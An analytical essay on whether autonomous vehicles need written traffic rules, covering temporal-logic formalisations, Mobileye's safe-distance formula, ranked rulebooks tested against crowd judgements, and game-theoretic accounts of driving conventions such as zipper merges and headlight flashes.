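A company that drops written rules from its planner will still need them to judge how well the planner works, because training doesn't supply a standard for revising it. Prakken argued that even a vehicle that never reasons about law needs a formal specification of traffic law behind it, so that its designers can check its behaviour and update it when the law changes. The correct verdict on a manoeuvre often depends on several articles and the priorities between them, which a tester can't reliably track by reading the statute.

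## Formal rules, ranked rules and how well they match human judgement

Engineers can try to show that an AV is safe by driving it a very long way and counting the crashes, or by writing down what safe driving requires and proving that the software complies. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that counting crashes is infeasible for the rare events that matter most. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and guess that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that. Even a test that long could mislead, since a fleet with exactly that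 accident rate would have about a 37% chance of finishing it without a fatal accident. They add that the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

The thousandfold target is only a guess, and a small correction to the code surely doesn't make all earlier miles useless. Mobileye also has an interest here, because it is proposing its own model as the standard. But the basic point is sound, because a proof, unlike road testing alone, can cover situations that never came up on any test drive.

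A regulator can also adopt a written rule, publish it and apply it to every manufacturer. Engineers can search a set of formal rules for contradictions before any vehicle encounters one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating each traffic rule into a timed automaton (a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached) and running several in parallel to identify rules that may conflict.

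### The boldest version of the case

*AUTO-DISCERN* goes further than most work in this tradition. Its developers, at the University of Texas at Dallas, believe that people use few commonsense rules when they drive, and by 2021 they had catalogued 35. They write each rule as a default with exceptions, such as "change to the left lane if there is an obstacle ahead, unless that lane is occupied." The program can print the chain of rules behind every decision. Defaults can also catch perception errors. If a strip of tape makes a 35 mph sign look like an 85 mph sign, a default about reasonable city speeds keeps the vehicle from speeding up.

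According to its developers, such a system in theory "will never make a wrong decision" if its rules and inputs are correct. If they are right about how few rules it needs, De Freitas is wrong, and the ideal set of instructions would fit on a few pages.

Their evidence for this is thin. They ran the program on hand-labelled frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and the results they tabulate are running times (0.4 seconds for an average city frame). They also report that the program decided correctly in every scene they took from failures of machine-learning systems, but they seem to have written at least one of the rules with such a scene in mind.

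The word "provided" also introduces two large assumptions, that the inputs are correct and that the rules are correct. The program treats the left lane as clear when it has no evidence that something is in it, so if the cameras miss a motorcycle, the program still concludes that the lane is clear. The developers can fairly call that an incorrect input. The assumption about the rules is harder to set aside, because the dispute is about whether anyone can write a finite set of correct rules. Trying to write a single correct rule gives some idea of the difficulty.

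### One traffic rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always", "until" and "eventually", to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it to translate the German rules for dual carriageways. Each rule has the form

always (premise ⇒ conclusion).

A rule's premise describes when the rule applies, and its conclusion describes what the driver must then do. Exceptions go in the premise, each with a "not" in front.

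German law allows drivers to overtake only on the left. A simplified translation in this style, for a car *i* and another car *j*, would be:

always ( behind(*i*, *j*) and right(*i*, *j*) and not dense(*i*) and not town(*i*) and not special-lane(*i*) ⇒ not [ right(*i*, *j*) until ( right(*i*, *j*) and in-front(*i*, *j*) ) ] )

Under this formula, if *i* is behind *j* in a lane further to the right, it must not pass *j* on that side unless an exception applies. "Town" stands for roads in built-up areas other than motorways, and "special-lane" for acceleration, deceleration and diverging lanes, where the law lets drivers on the right go faster under certain conditions. A computer can check this formula against a recorded journey, and a planner can use it to reject candidate trajectories.

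Whoever turns the statute into a formula has to decide several things the statute leaves open, including what overtaking means. Neither the German road traffic regulations nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic defines it. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back, but German courts have held that passing is enough, and Esterle and colleagues follow the courts. Under this definition, a driver who never changes lane can overtake illegally just by going faster than the traffic to the left.

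Density is another example. The law permits passing on the right in dense traffic but doesn't define "dense". Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense around a car when at least a set number of vehicles are within a set distance of it, so someone has to choose both numbers. If an engineer chose eight vehicles within 100 metres, passing on the right would be illegal until the eighth vehicle came within that distance.

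Whoever writes the formula must also decide when it checks for dense traffic. The formula above checks while *i* is still behind *j*. If a queue forms when the two cars are already side by side, and *i* then edges ahead, the formula counts a breach, although the law allows drivers on the right to go faster in a queue. A further clause would fix this, but the need for it is easy to miss.

Other rules in the same set needed similar choices. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Courts have interpreted this as at least 10 km/h faster for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues applied the same figure to cars because they had no other figure to use. When they tested their rules on a public dataset of human driving, they found errors in their definitions.

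The exercise also exposed what looks like a flaw in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles in one at a time, which is called a zip merge. According to Esterle and colleagues, these two rules contradict each other because the regulations don't make the zip merge an exception to right of way. A driver whose lane is ending may not force the merge if others refuse to make room, and after a crash the drivers often share the blame. People cope with this every day, but a program that had to satisfy both rules would have no lawful option in some merges. Formalising the rules at least shows legislators what they need to repair.

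Esterle and colleagues applied the method to dual carriageways and left out pedestrians, cyclists and poor visibility. Researchers have since extended it well beyond that setting. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) cites a formalisation of German intersection rules in metric temporal logic, which can also express durations. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a project on Queensland overtaking rules that resolved conflicts by giving some rules priority over others. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists a system that uses a language model to draft such formulas, which could make translating rules into logic much faster.

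Faster translation won't settle whether a formula means the same as the law. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call this the congruence problem in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). They came across it while formalising part of German traffic law. It matters in practice because United Nations regulations require developers to demonstrate that their systems comply with local traffic rules. A proof can establish that a vehicle always satisfies a formula, but whether the formula captures what a court would say about "dense traffic" is a question for lawyers.

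### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model is probably the strongest case for formal rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that absolute safety is impossible, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They aim instead for a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

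Their starting point is the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

They then give each rule a mathematical form. For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they assume the worst case that a following driver should reasonably prepare for. The car in front brakes hard, while the car behind takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up during that time. The car behind then brakes, but less hard than the car in front.

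Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *v_f* the speed of the front car. Let *ρ* be the rear car's response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time, and *b_min* the least braking it will then apply. Let *b_max* be the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. During the response time, the rear car travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *ρa*. It then needs a further (*v* + *ρa*)² ÷ (2*b_min*) to stop. The front car stops after *v_f*² ÷ (2*b_max*). The smallest safe gap is the difference:

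*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² ÷ (2*b_min*) − *v_f*² ÷ (2*b_max*)

(If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and *a*, *b_min* and *b_max* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

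When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may take up to *ρ* seconds to respond, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than *b_max* or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that there are no collisions in the lengthwise part of the model. The calculation takes little computing power, because the car can work out a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one.

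This result is substantial because the formula covers cases that nobody listed in advance, as does the Dutch rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

But the formula's result depends heavily on the numbers put into it. In the table, both cars are still travelling at 20 metres per second and *a* is still 2.

| Response time (s) | Rear car's least braking, *b_min* (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking, *b_max* (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
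|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 4 | no limit | 81.5 |

Raising *b_min* from 4 to 6 shortens the gap by 20 metres. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe gap, a lane could carry about 1,180 cars an hour with *b_min* at 4 and about 1,760 with it at 6. A gap of 56.5 metres may also be long enough that other drivers keep moving into it, and the following car then has to drop back each time.

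*b_max* is even harder to choose, because the rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. With no limit, the formula treats every car ahead as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". With a limit of 8, a car that brakes at 10 would stop 5 metres shorter than calculated, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The researchers want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

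Setting the parameters therefore requires a judgement about normal driving that can't be derived from the mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that being careful "must follow societal norms whose definitions are fluid". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a logic of obligation and permission, makes a similar point about the model's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving. It calls these notions fundamentally social because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

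Defenders of explicit rules can reply that society needs to supply only a handful of numbers and the rest follows by proof. That is a much smaller task than writing an instruction for every situation. But following distance suits calculation unusually well. The model's other rules use words such as "recklessly" and "careful", which need far more interpretation before anyone can calculate with them.

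### When rules conflict

A vehicle can't always obey every rule. If a fallen branch blocks a lane bordered by a solid line, the driver has to stop, squeeze past or cross the line. A formula that returns only "satisfied" or "violated" doesn't help much in choosing among these options.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to choose between conflicting rules. They were building self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Censi later co-wrote the 2021 paper on common-sense tests with De Freitas, so it is evidently possible to have doubts about an ideal list of instructions and still write many rules.

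A rulebook is a finite set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the seriousness of the breach. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show why the choice of score matters. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score whether it exceeds it by a little or a lot. If the score is the number of seconds above the limit, four seconds at up to 90 km/h counts as better than ten seconds at up to 50. Multiplying the time by the greatest excess gives 4 × 45 = 180 for the faster car and 10 × 5 = 50 for the slower one, which seems closer to most people's judgement.

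The priorities form a pre-order, in which one rule may outrank another, two rules may rank equally, or two rules may have no ranking relative to each other. The planner treats trajectory *x* as at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more seriously than *y*, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less seriously than *y*. When the rules are strictly ranked from most to least important, this means comparing the trajectories' scores on the top rule and moving to the next rule only if they tie.

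Censi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an obstacle in the road and four possible trajectories. In the table, 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blockage: don't end up behind the obstacle | Lane keeping: don't cross the lane boundary | Clearance: don't pass too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
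| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose that blockage has the highest rank and length the lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but unranked against each other. Trajectory *a* is then the worst, because it alone gets stuck. Trajectory *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But *b* and *c* are not comparable, because the car that squeezes past in its lane does better on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and neither trajectory violates the higher-ranked blockage rule. Censi and colleagues regard this as a strength, since it leaves engineers free to settle details that the rulebook's writers didn't care about.

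But somebody has to rank the two rules before the car can move. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. When Censi and colleagues ran nuTonomy's planner with each ranking, its path past a stationary vehicle changed in this way.

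The right ranking presumably depends on the obstacle. A driver can pass a traffic cone at a distance that would be alarming next to a parked car with somebody about to open a door. The rulebook could include separate clearance rules for cones and car doors, but each added rule makes it longer.

In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one of them coming the wrong way in the car's own lane, so that the car could no longer avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked higher, the planner kept the car in its lane, which meant a faster impact. An engineer could make that choice with one line in a file, but Censi and colleagues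 say it shouldn't be up to engineers. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They think human safety should come first, but consider the ranking of the other main groups of rules open for discussion.

#### Adding to a rulebook later

Engineers can extend a rulebook, which matters for De Freitas's idea of gradual integration. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every strict preference between trajectories already in the rulebook. Engineers can rank two rules that had no ranking, merge rules of equal rank into one combined score, or add a new rule at the bottom. A country could therefore adopt an international rulebook and refine it for its own roads without reversing the strict preferences others had agreed on.

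Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom is, in their words, "a potentially destructive operation", because it can reverse decisions that the rulebook previously got right. This is a real limitation, because many of the rules that operators discover they need after launch can't go at the bottom. In May 2026, for example, Waymo's software lacked the instruction that an officer's signal to stop remains in force after a van hides the officer. That instruction would do little good if it ranked below passenger comfort. Engineers can insert it higher up, but they then have to check again which other decisions have changed.

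In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A car company can manage 200 rules, but ranking them individually would mean deciding the order of 19,900 pairs, compared with 66 for a dozen groups. The estimate covers only those two places' rules as the company understood them, and it doesn't show that a car following all 200 would drive as people expect.

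### Tests against people's judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Reasonable Crowd*. Most of them worked at Motional, a self-driving company in Boston. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios, with several ways for a car to drive through each, and asked people to watch videos of two drives through the same scenario and choose the more reasonable one. Sixty-five people, who had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 answers, about 24 per pair. The researchers used these answers to calculate which drive the crowd as a whole preferred.

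Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Lower-ranked rules covered areas such as clearance, the speed limit and lane keeping. The rulebook produced no preference for 118 pairs, mostly because the experts hadn't ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It matched the crowd's judgement on 78.9% of the remaining pairs.

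Five years later, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger rulebook on the same data. It has 19 rules, which they describe as the most extensive formal collection so far, though such counts are hard to compare because other researchers divide up traffic law differently. Nineteen rules can be strictly ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, and ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways if some pairs may remain unranked. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups. Their rulebook matched the crowd's judgements on 80.9% of pairs, in a test that used only 15 of the rules because the data didn't suit those on progress and comfort.

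| Method | Did it learn from the crowd's answers? | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rulebook, on the pairs it could compare (Helou and colleagues) | no | 78.9% |
| Random forest, a learned model that uses the same 14 scores (Helou and colleagues) | yes | 82.3% |
| Grouped rulebook with one ranking (Chang and colleagues) | no | 80.9% |
| Grouped rulebook with a separate ranking for each scenario (Chang and colleagues) | yes | about 86% |
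| Median individual viewer (Helou and colleagues) | – | 84.1% |

These results at first seem excellent for explicit rules. A short list that experts wrote in advance, with one fixed ranking, came within a few percentage points of a typical person and did nearly as well as a model trained on the answers.

However, the comparison with the typical person makes the rules look better than they are. People mostly disagreed with the crowd about close calls, where the crowd itself was divided, but the expert rulebook also got clear cases wrong. Helou and colleagues report that, on the 763 pairs where more than 90% of viewers made the same choice, the rulebook matched the crowd only 86.8% of the time, even with a small learned decision tree to fill in the pairs it couldn't compare. That left about a hundred disagreements. The random forest matched the crowd on 93.3% of these pairs. Overall, about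 three-quarters of the viewers agreed with the crowd more often than the rulebook and tree together did.

For the same reason, a method could exceed 84%. Chang and colleagues attribute much of their rulebook's shortfall to differences between people, which must be part of the explanation. But a method that predicts the majority's judgement can in principle do better than most individuals, just as a good poll can predict an election better than one voter's ballot.

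The 86% figure needs even more caution. To obtain it, Chang and colleagues kept safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the best ranking of the other groups in each scenario separately. They again left out progress and comfort, so four groups remained, with 24 possible orders. Each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so choosing the best of 24 orders would raise the score somewhat even if context made no difference. They don't report a test on pairs that the search hadn't used. Their conclusion that the right ranking depends on context is plausible, but the gain of five percentage points probably overstates the effect of context.

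All these figures come from scenarios set in sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and with other road users who didn't react to the car. Viewers chose between two finished drives, which is easier than coming up with a good one. The two studies that tested the rulebook idea were not fully independent of the original rulebook paper, since Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote all three.

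### Where the rules and the people disagree

The individual disagreements tell us more about De Freitas's claim than the percentages do.

Some of these disagreements look like ordinary calibration errors. In one scenario, the rulebook counted a car as too close to a pedestrian who was off the road, so it favoured a drive in which the car changed lanes. None of the 14 viewers agreed with that choice, and Helou and colleagues thought the required distance might be too large. In another, 33 of 34 viewers preferred a slower car that passed closer to a pedestrian over a faster one that left more room, so the rule probably gave speed too little weight. Engineers can correct such errors once they have the data. When Chang and colleagues tuned the numbers in their own rules, agreement rose from 80.9% to 81.8%.

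Other cases showed that the experts had forgotten to include some rules, even the basic one that cars must give way to people on a pedestrian crossing.

In a more awkward case, the strict ranking itself gave a result that all 14 viewers rejected. They preferred a drive in which the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one in which it passed much too close to a vehicle on the right. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above clearance, so even a slight breach of the higher rule outweighed a serious breach of the lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule below some threshold, which they would learn from data. That may well work, but it would make the rulebook harder to understand, and the threshold would come from observing what people accept.

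The results also depend on how the rules define their terms. When Chang and colleagues judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by checking only its centre instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference reversed in 69 pairs and agreement fell to about 79%. Changing the definition of which vehicles are "in front" reversed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule was decisive in 251 cases, and so changed the explanation an investigator would receive for the car's behaviour.

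Agreement with people shouldn't be the only standard, though, and one scenario shows a clear advantage of written rules. The car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The random forest and another learned model both favoured hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook couldn't, because its top rule protects people outside vehicles, and 29 of 34 viewers agreed with the rulebook. A method can match people more often on average and still fail in the cases that matter most, which is a good reason to reject the dispensability claim, the idea that a system with enough examples of human driving needs no written rules.

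The tests give the quality claim moderate support. The experts knew the driving conditions, chose their rules carefully and didn't have to deal with bad weather or broken traffic lights, yet ordinary drivers sometimes unanimously rejected their list. A defender of rules can fairly reply that each failure was easy to understand and most had an obvious fix. The studies can't show whether such fixes would eventually run out.

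A ranking that suits one situation can be wrong in another. Chang and colleagues note that an ambulance on duty may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. A designer can write a further rule for choosing the ranking, but that leads back to the regress of rules about rules.

Their most instructive case involves several pedestrians who walk up to the car. The standard ranking put clearance above predictability, so the rulebook favoured changing lanes or otherwise evading them. Most viewers wanted the car to keep to its course. The pedestrians had reduced the distance themselves, and a sudden swerve would have been harder for everyone to anticipate. Chang and colleagues' search fixed the case by ranking predictability above clearance in that scenario. They acknowledge, though, that the real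 omission may have been that the rulebook measured the distance to the pedestrians but didn't account for who had reduced it.

A rule that made this distinction could be quite short, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety already assigns responsibility in a similar way when one car hits another. To write a rule that covers pedestrians, an engineer would have to know what pedestrians expect of a car when they step towards it, and what they think its passengers and other drivers expect of them.

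## Driving conventions: how road users coordinate without written rules

Road users often need to base their actions on what others are about to do, while those others face the same problem. Yet strangers pass each other safely all day without discussing it. David Hume gave a similar example of two men who row a boat in time with each other, although neither has promised the other anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits Hume with the first systematic account of such arrangements, which David Lewis developed much further in *Convention* (1969).

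### Convention, norm, law and habit

Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. In slightly simplified form, he counts a regular way of acting in a recurring situation as a convention in some group if:

- everyone in the group acts that way;
- everyone expects everyone else to act that way;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
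- once all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last one conforms too;
- there is an incompatible alternative, and everyone would have wanted full conformity to that if nearly everyone had adopted it instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

Driving on the right in the United States easily qualifies as a convention. Each driver keeps right because the others do, and wants anyone who doesn't to keep right too. Keeping left would have worked just as well, as Sweden showed in September 1967, when the whole country switched from left to right overnight.

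Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from social norms by the expectations that lead people to conform. To follow a convention, people need only believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and prefer to follow it if others do. To follow a social norm, they must also believe that enough others think people *ought* to follow it and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). The extra expectation matters because social norms often require people to act against their immediate interest. Laws differ from both in that the state sets them out explicitly and attaches formal penalties.

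| | Why a driver does it | What a breach brings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | It suits the driver, whatever others do | Nothing | Adjusting the seat before setting off |
| Convention | Others do it | Confusion or a crash | Keeping to the right |
| Norm | Others do it and think one should | Blame | Letting one car in where lanes merge |
| Law | The state requires it | An official penalty | Stopping at a red light |

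One action can belong in several rows. Keeping right is a law as well as a convention, but nearly everyone would still do it if the state abolished the fine, so drivers keep right mainly because of the convention.

Part of Bicchieri's account fits roads badly. She holds that a lone person who departs from a convention in a large group mainly hurts himself, which is true of someone who bows when everyone else shakes hands. But a driver on the wrong side of a motorway may kill a stranger. This danger is probably one reason breaches of driving conventions attract so much anger. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms even without such danger, because anyone who breaks one acts against other people's known preferences. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this tendency doesn't make blame part of what a convention *is*. Her objection matters for the definition, but an AV's designers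 still have to plan for the tendency, since a car that breaks a convention will annoy people as well as confuse them.

### A game for two drivers

Suppose two drivers reach opposite ends of a narrow stretch of road at the same moment. Only one can pass at a time, and there are no signs. Each driver can go or wait. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's.

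| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 3, 2 | −20, −20 |
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both drivers want one of them to get moving, and each would slightly prefer to be that one. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver waits. The average payoffs are then

going: 3*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 23*p* − 20

waiting: 0 × *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

Going is better on average when 23*p* − 20 is greater than 2 − 2*p*, so *p*, the probability that the other driver waits, must be above 22 ÷ 25, or 0.88. At 80%, a driver might feel fairly sure that the other will wait, but going still averages −1.6, compared with 0.4 for waiting.

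Two such drivers do badly when nothing distinguishes them. If both follow the same policy, the only stable one is to go at random 12% of the time. They then both wait in 77% of encounters and crash in 1.4%, and each averages 0.24. If they instead share a convention that the vehicle going uphill has priority, one always goes and the other waits. Each driver's average rises to 2.5 if each is going uphill half the time.

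The convention gives drivers the confidence they lacked because it lets them predict what a stranger will do from their experience of other drivers. A driver who has gone uphill a hundred times and seen 97 downhill drivers wait can put *p* at about 0.97, which makes going worth 2.31 and waiting only 0.06. The downhill driver needs far less confidence, because waiting is better whenever the chance that the uphill driver will go exceeds 12%. The convention therefore survives a few rude or ignorant drivers, but it collapses if more than 12% of downhill drivers fail to wait.

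Some later philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, describe conventions as correlated equilibria, in which people tie their actions to something they can all observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as an example. On the narrow road, drivers use the slope in the same way. This works only if both parties observe the same thing. The slope is rarely in dispute, but under a convention of "first to arrive goes first", a half-second difference between an AV's measurement and a human driver's judgment may give them different answers about who arrived first, and then both wait or both go.

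A real crash is also much worse than this game assumes. If the payoff from a crash is −*c*, the threshold becomes (*c* + 2) ÷ (*c* + 5), so a payoff of −2,000 raises it to 99.85%. Few conventions are that reliable on their own. Drivers compensate by watching each other and changing their minds as they approach.

#### A car that always waits

An AV's designers could avoid the −20 by programming the car to wait every time, but other drivers would soon notice. Suppose a driver starts with no idea how such cars behave and uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of another wait. After *n* waits in *n* encounters, the estimate is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After seven encounters it is 8/9, or about 0.889, and from then on the driver does better by going first, regardless of who is on the uphill side.

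Strictly speaking, the two have coordinated. "AVs wait and people go" is as stable as the uphill rule, and it gives the AV a payoff of 2 each time. But the game covers only one encounter, and at a busy junction the AV meets one driver after another. If they have all learned that the AV will wait, it waits for all of them. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's cars had got stuck this way at a four-way stop during a 2009 test. Its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, while their drivers kept edging forward.

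The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2017 that pedestrians would learn the same lesson. He thought AVs might be stuck for hours at a crossing in Central Square, a busy shopping district in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that people might tease them by pretending to step off the kerb. He also mentioned a manufacturer that made its test vehicles look identical to its ordinary cars so that other drivers wouldn't take advantage of them. That precaution makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a driver who can't tell which cars are AVs won't learn anything about them from seven encounters.

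### Three local customs

Many driving customs fit the definitions less neatly than the choice of which side of the road to drive on. One example is the zipper merge, in which drivers take turns where a lane ends. Tennant and colleagues sort the rules of the road into four layers: the laws of physics, legal requirements, official advice, and what people tend to do. The zipper merge belongs to different layers in different countries. German law requires it, the British Highway Code recommends it at low speeds, and in many other places only social pressure supports it.

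Taking turns at a merge isn't a pure convention in Lewis's sense, because drivers' interests conflict. A driver in the continuing lane would like everyone else to take turns while she closes the gap in front of her and saves a couple of seconds. She doesn't, mostly because she believes others think she should let one car in, and because she might get a horn or a glare. That makes taking turns a norm by Bicchieri's test. Some places also have a competing norm, that considerate drivers change lanes early and join the queue. People who follow it see a car that drives to the end of the closing lane as jumping the queue and may block it. The same manoeuvre by an AV can therefore be polite in one town and rude in another.

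A flash of the headlights is closer to a pure convention, since almost any meaning would do if everyone shared it. In Britain, drivers commonly flash to say "after you", although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to alert others to their presence. In Italy and several other countries, a flash usually means "I'm coming through". In the United States, it may warn that police are checking speeds ahead. These differences show why Lewis defined a convention relative to a population. A British driver on the narrow road who sees a flash might put the chance that the other driver will wait at 95%. If the other driver means the opposite, the true chance may be 5%, and the average payoff from going is −18.85. An AV that ignored every flash would avoid this mistake, but in Britain it would leave the other driver waiting for a response.

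The "Pittsburgh left" is the hardest of the three to classify. When a traffic light in Pittsburgh turns green, oncoming drivers often let the first car turn left before they set off. On narrow streets without turning lanes, this keeps one car from holding up everyone behind it. The custom conflicts with the legal right of way, which raises separate problems. Lewis allowed for degrees of conventionality, and the Pittsburgh left is conventional only to a moderate degree, because visitors don't know about it and some residents disapprove.

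The game shows how a custom can survive in that condition. If 80% of oncoming drivers were willing to wait, turning as soon as the light changed would still be a bad bet, since 80% is below the threshold. So a careful driver first looks for a further sign, such as an oncoming car that stays put for a moment after the green or a wave from its driver. An AV in the oncoming lane may cause trouble here without breaking any rule. If it pauses after the light changes to check the junction for late cyclists, the driver opposite may take the pause as an invitation to turn.

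### Slowing down as a promise

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has spent years studying how drivers signal to each other through movement. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers combine different movements to make or accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or preferences. For example, a driver can leave a gap to offer someone a place in the queue, or creep over the line at a junction to ask for a turn.

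Slowing down near a crossing is probably the signal with the most at stake. Brooks describes how people cross the residential streets near his home in Cambridge, where there are few marked crossings. They wait for a small gap, step out cautiously and check that the approaching car is slowing before they commit to the middle of the road. Often they don't expect the nearest car to let them cross, but they do expect the one behind it to. At stop signs, they look for some acknowledgement from the driver before they walk in front of the car. They want to know that the driver has seen them and knows they are about to cross, which is a small piece of what Lewis calls common knowledge. When the driver's seat is empty, nobody can give that acknowledgement, so pedestrians have to rely more on how the car moves.

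Slowing is a less arbitrary signal than a headlight flash, because a car can't stop without slowing first. But drivers also slow down to turn or to look for a house number, so slowing doesn't always mean yielding. It still works like a promise, because pedestrians act on it and drivers know that they do. If a driver slows, sees someone step out and then accelerates, bystanders will blame her, even if she had the right of way.

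How far a pedestrian can rely on the signal depends on how often cars slow *without* yielding. Suppose half of all approaching cars are going to yield, that 90% of those slow early, and that only 5% of the others do. The chance that a slowing car will yield is then

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.025) ≈ 95%.

If 30% of the cars that aren't going to yield also slow early, the chance that a car slowing early will yield falls to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. With the payoffs from the two-driver game, that drop takes a pedestrian from safely above the threshold to well below it.

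Cautious software can produce this kind of ambiguous slowing. A planner that gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing may well slow the car a little, because this adds hardly any time to the trip and makes a later stop easier. The car is slowing only as a precaution, but to the pedestrian it looks like an offer to give way.

The danger comes if the software then changes its estimate. Suppose an AV slows from 10 to 5 metres per second as it approaches the crossing. The pedestrian hesitates for a second, so the software lowers the probability that she will cross. The car is 15 metres from the crossing when it begins to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, just as she steps out. At a steady 5 metres per second, it would have reached her after three seconds. Now it takes 2.1 seconds, by which time she has walked about three metres and is still in the lane. The AV would presumably brake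 again, and she would probably jump back. Even if nobody is hurt, the result is worse than if the car had kept a steady speed or stopped, although each responded sensibly to what the other seemed to be doing.

### AVs on video

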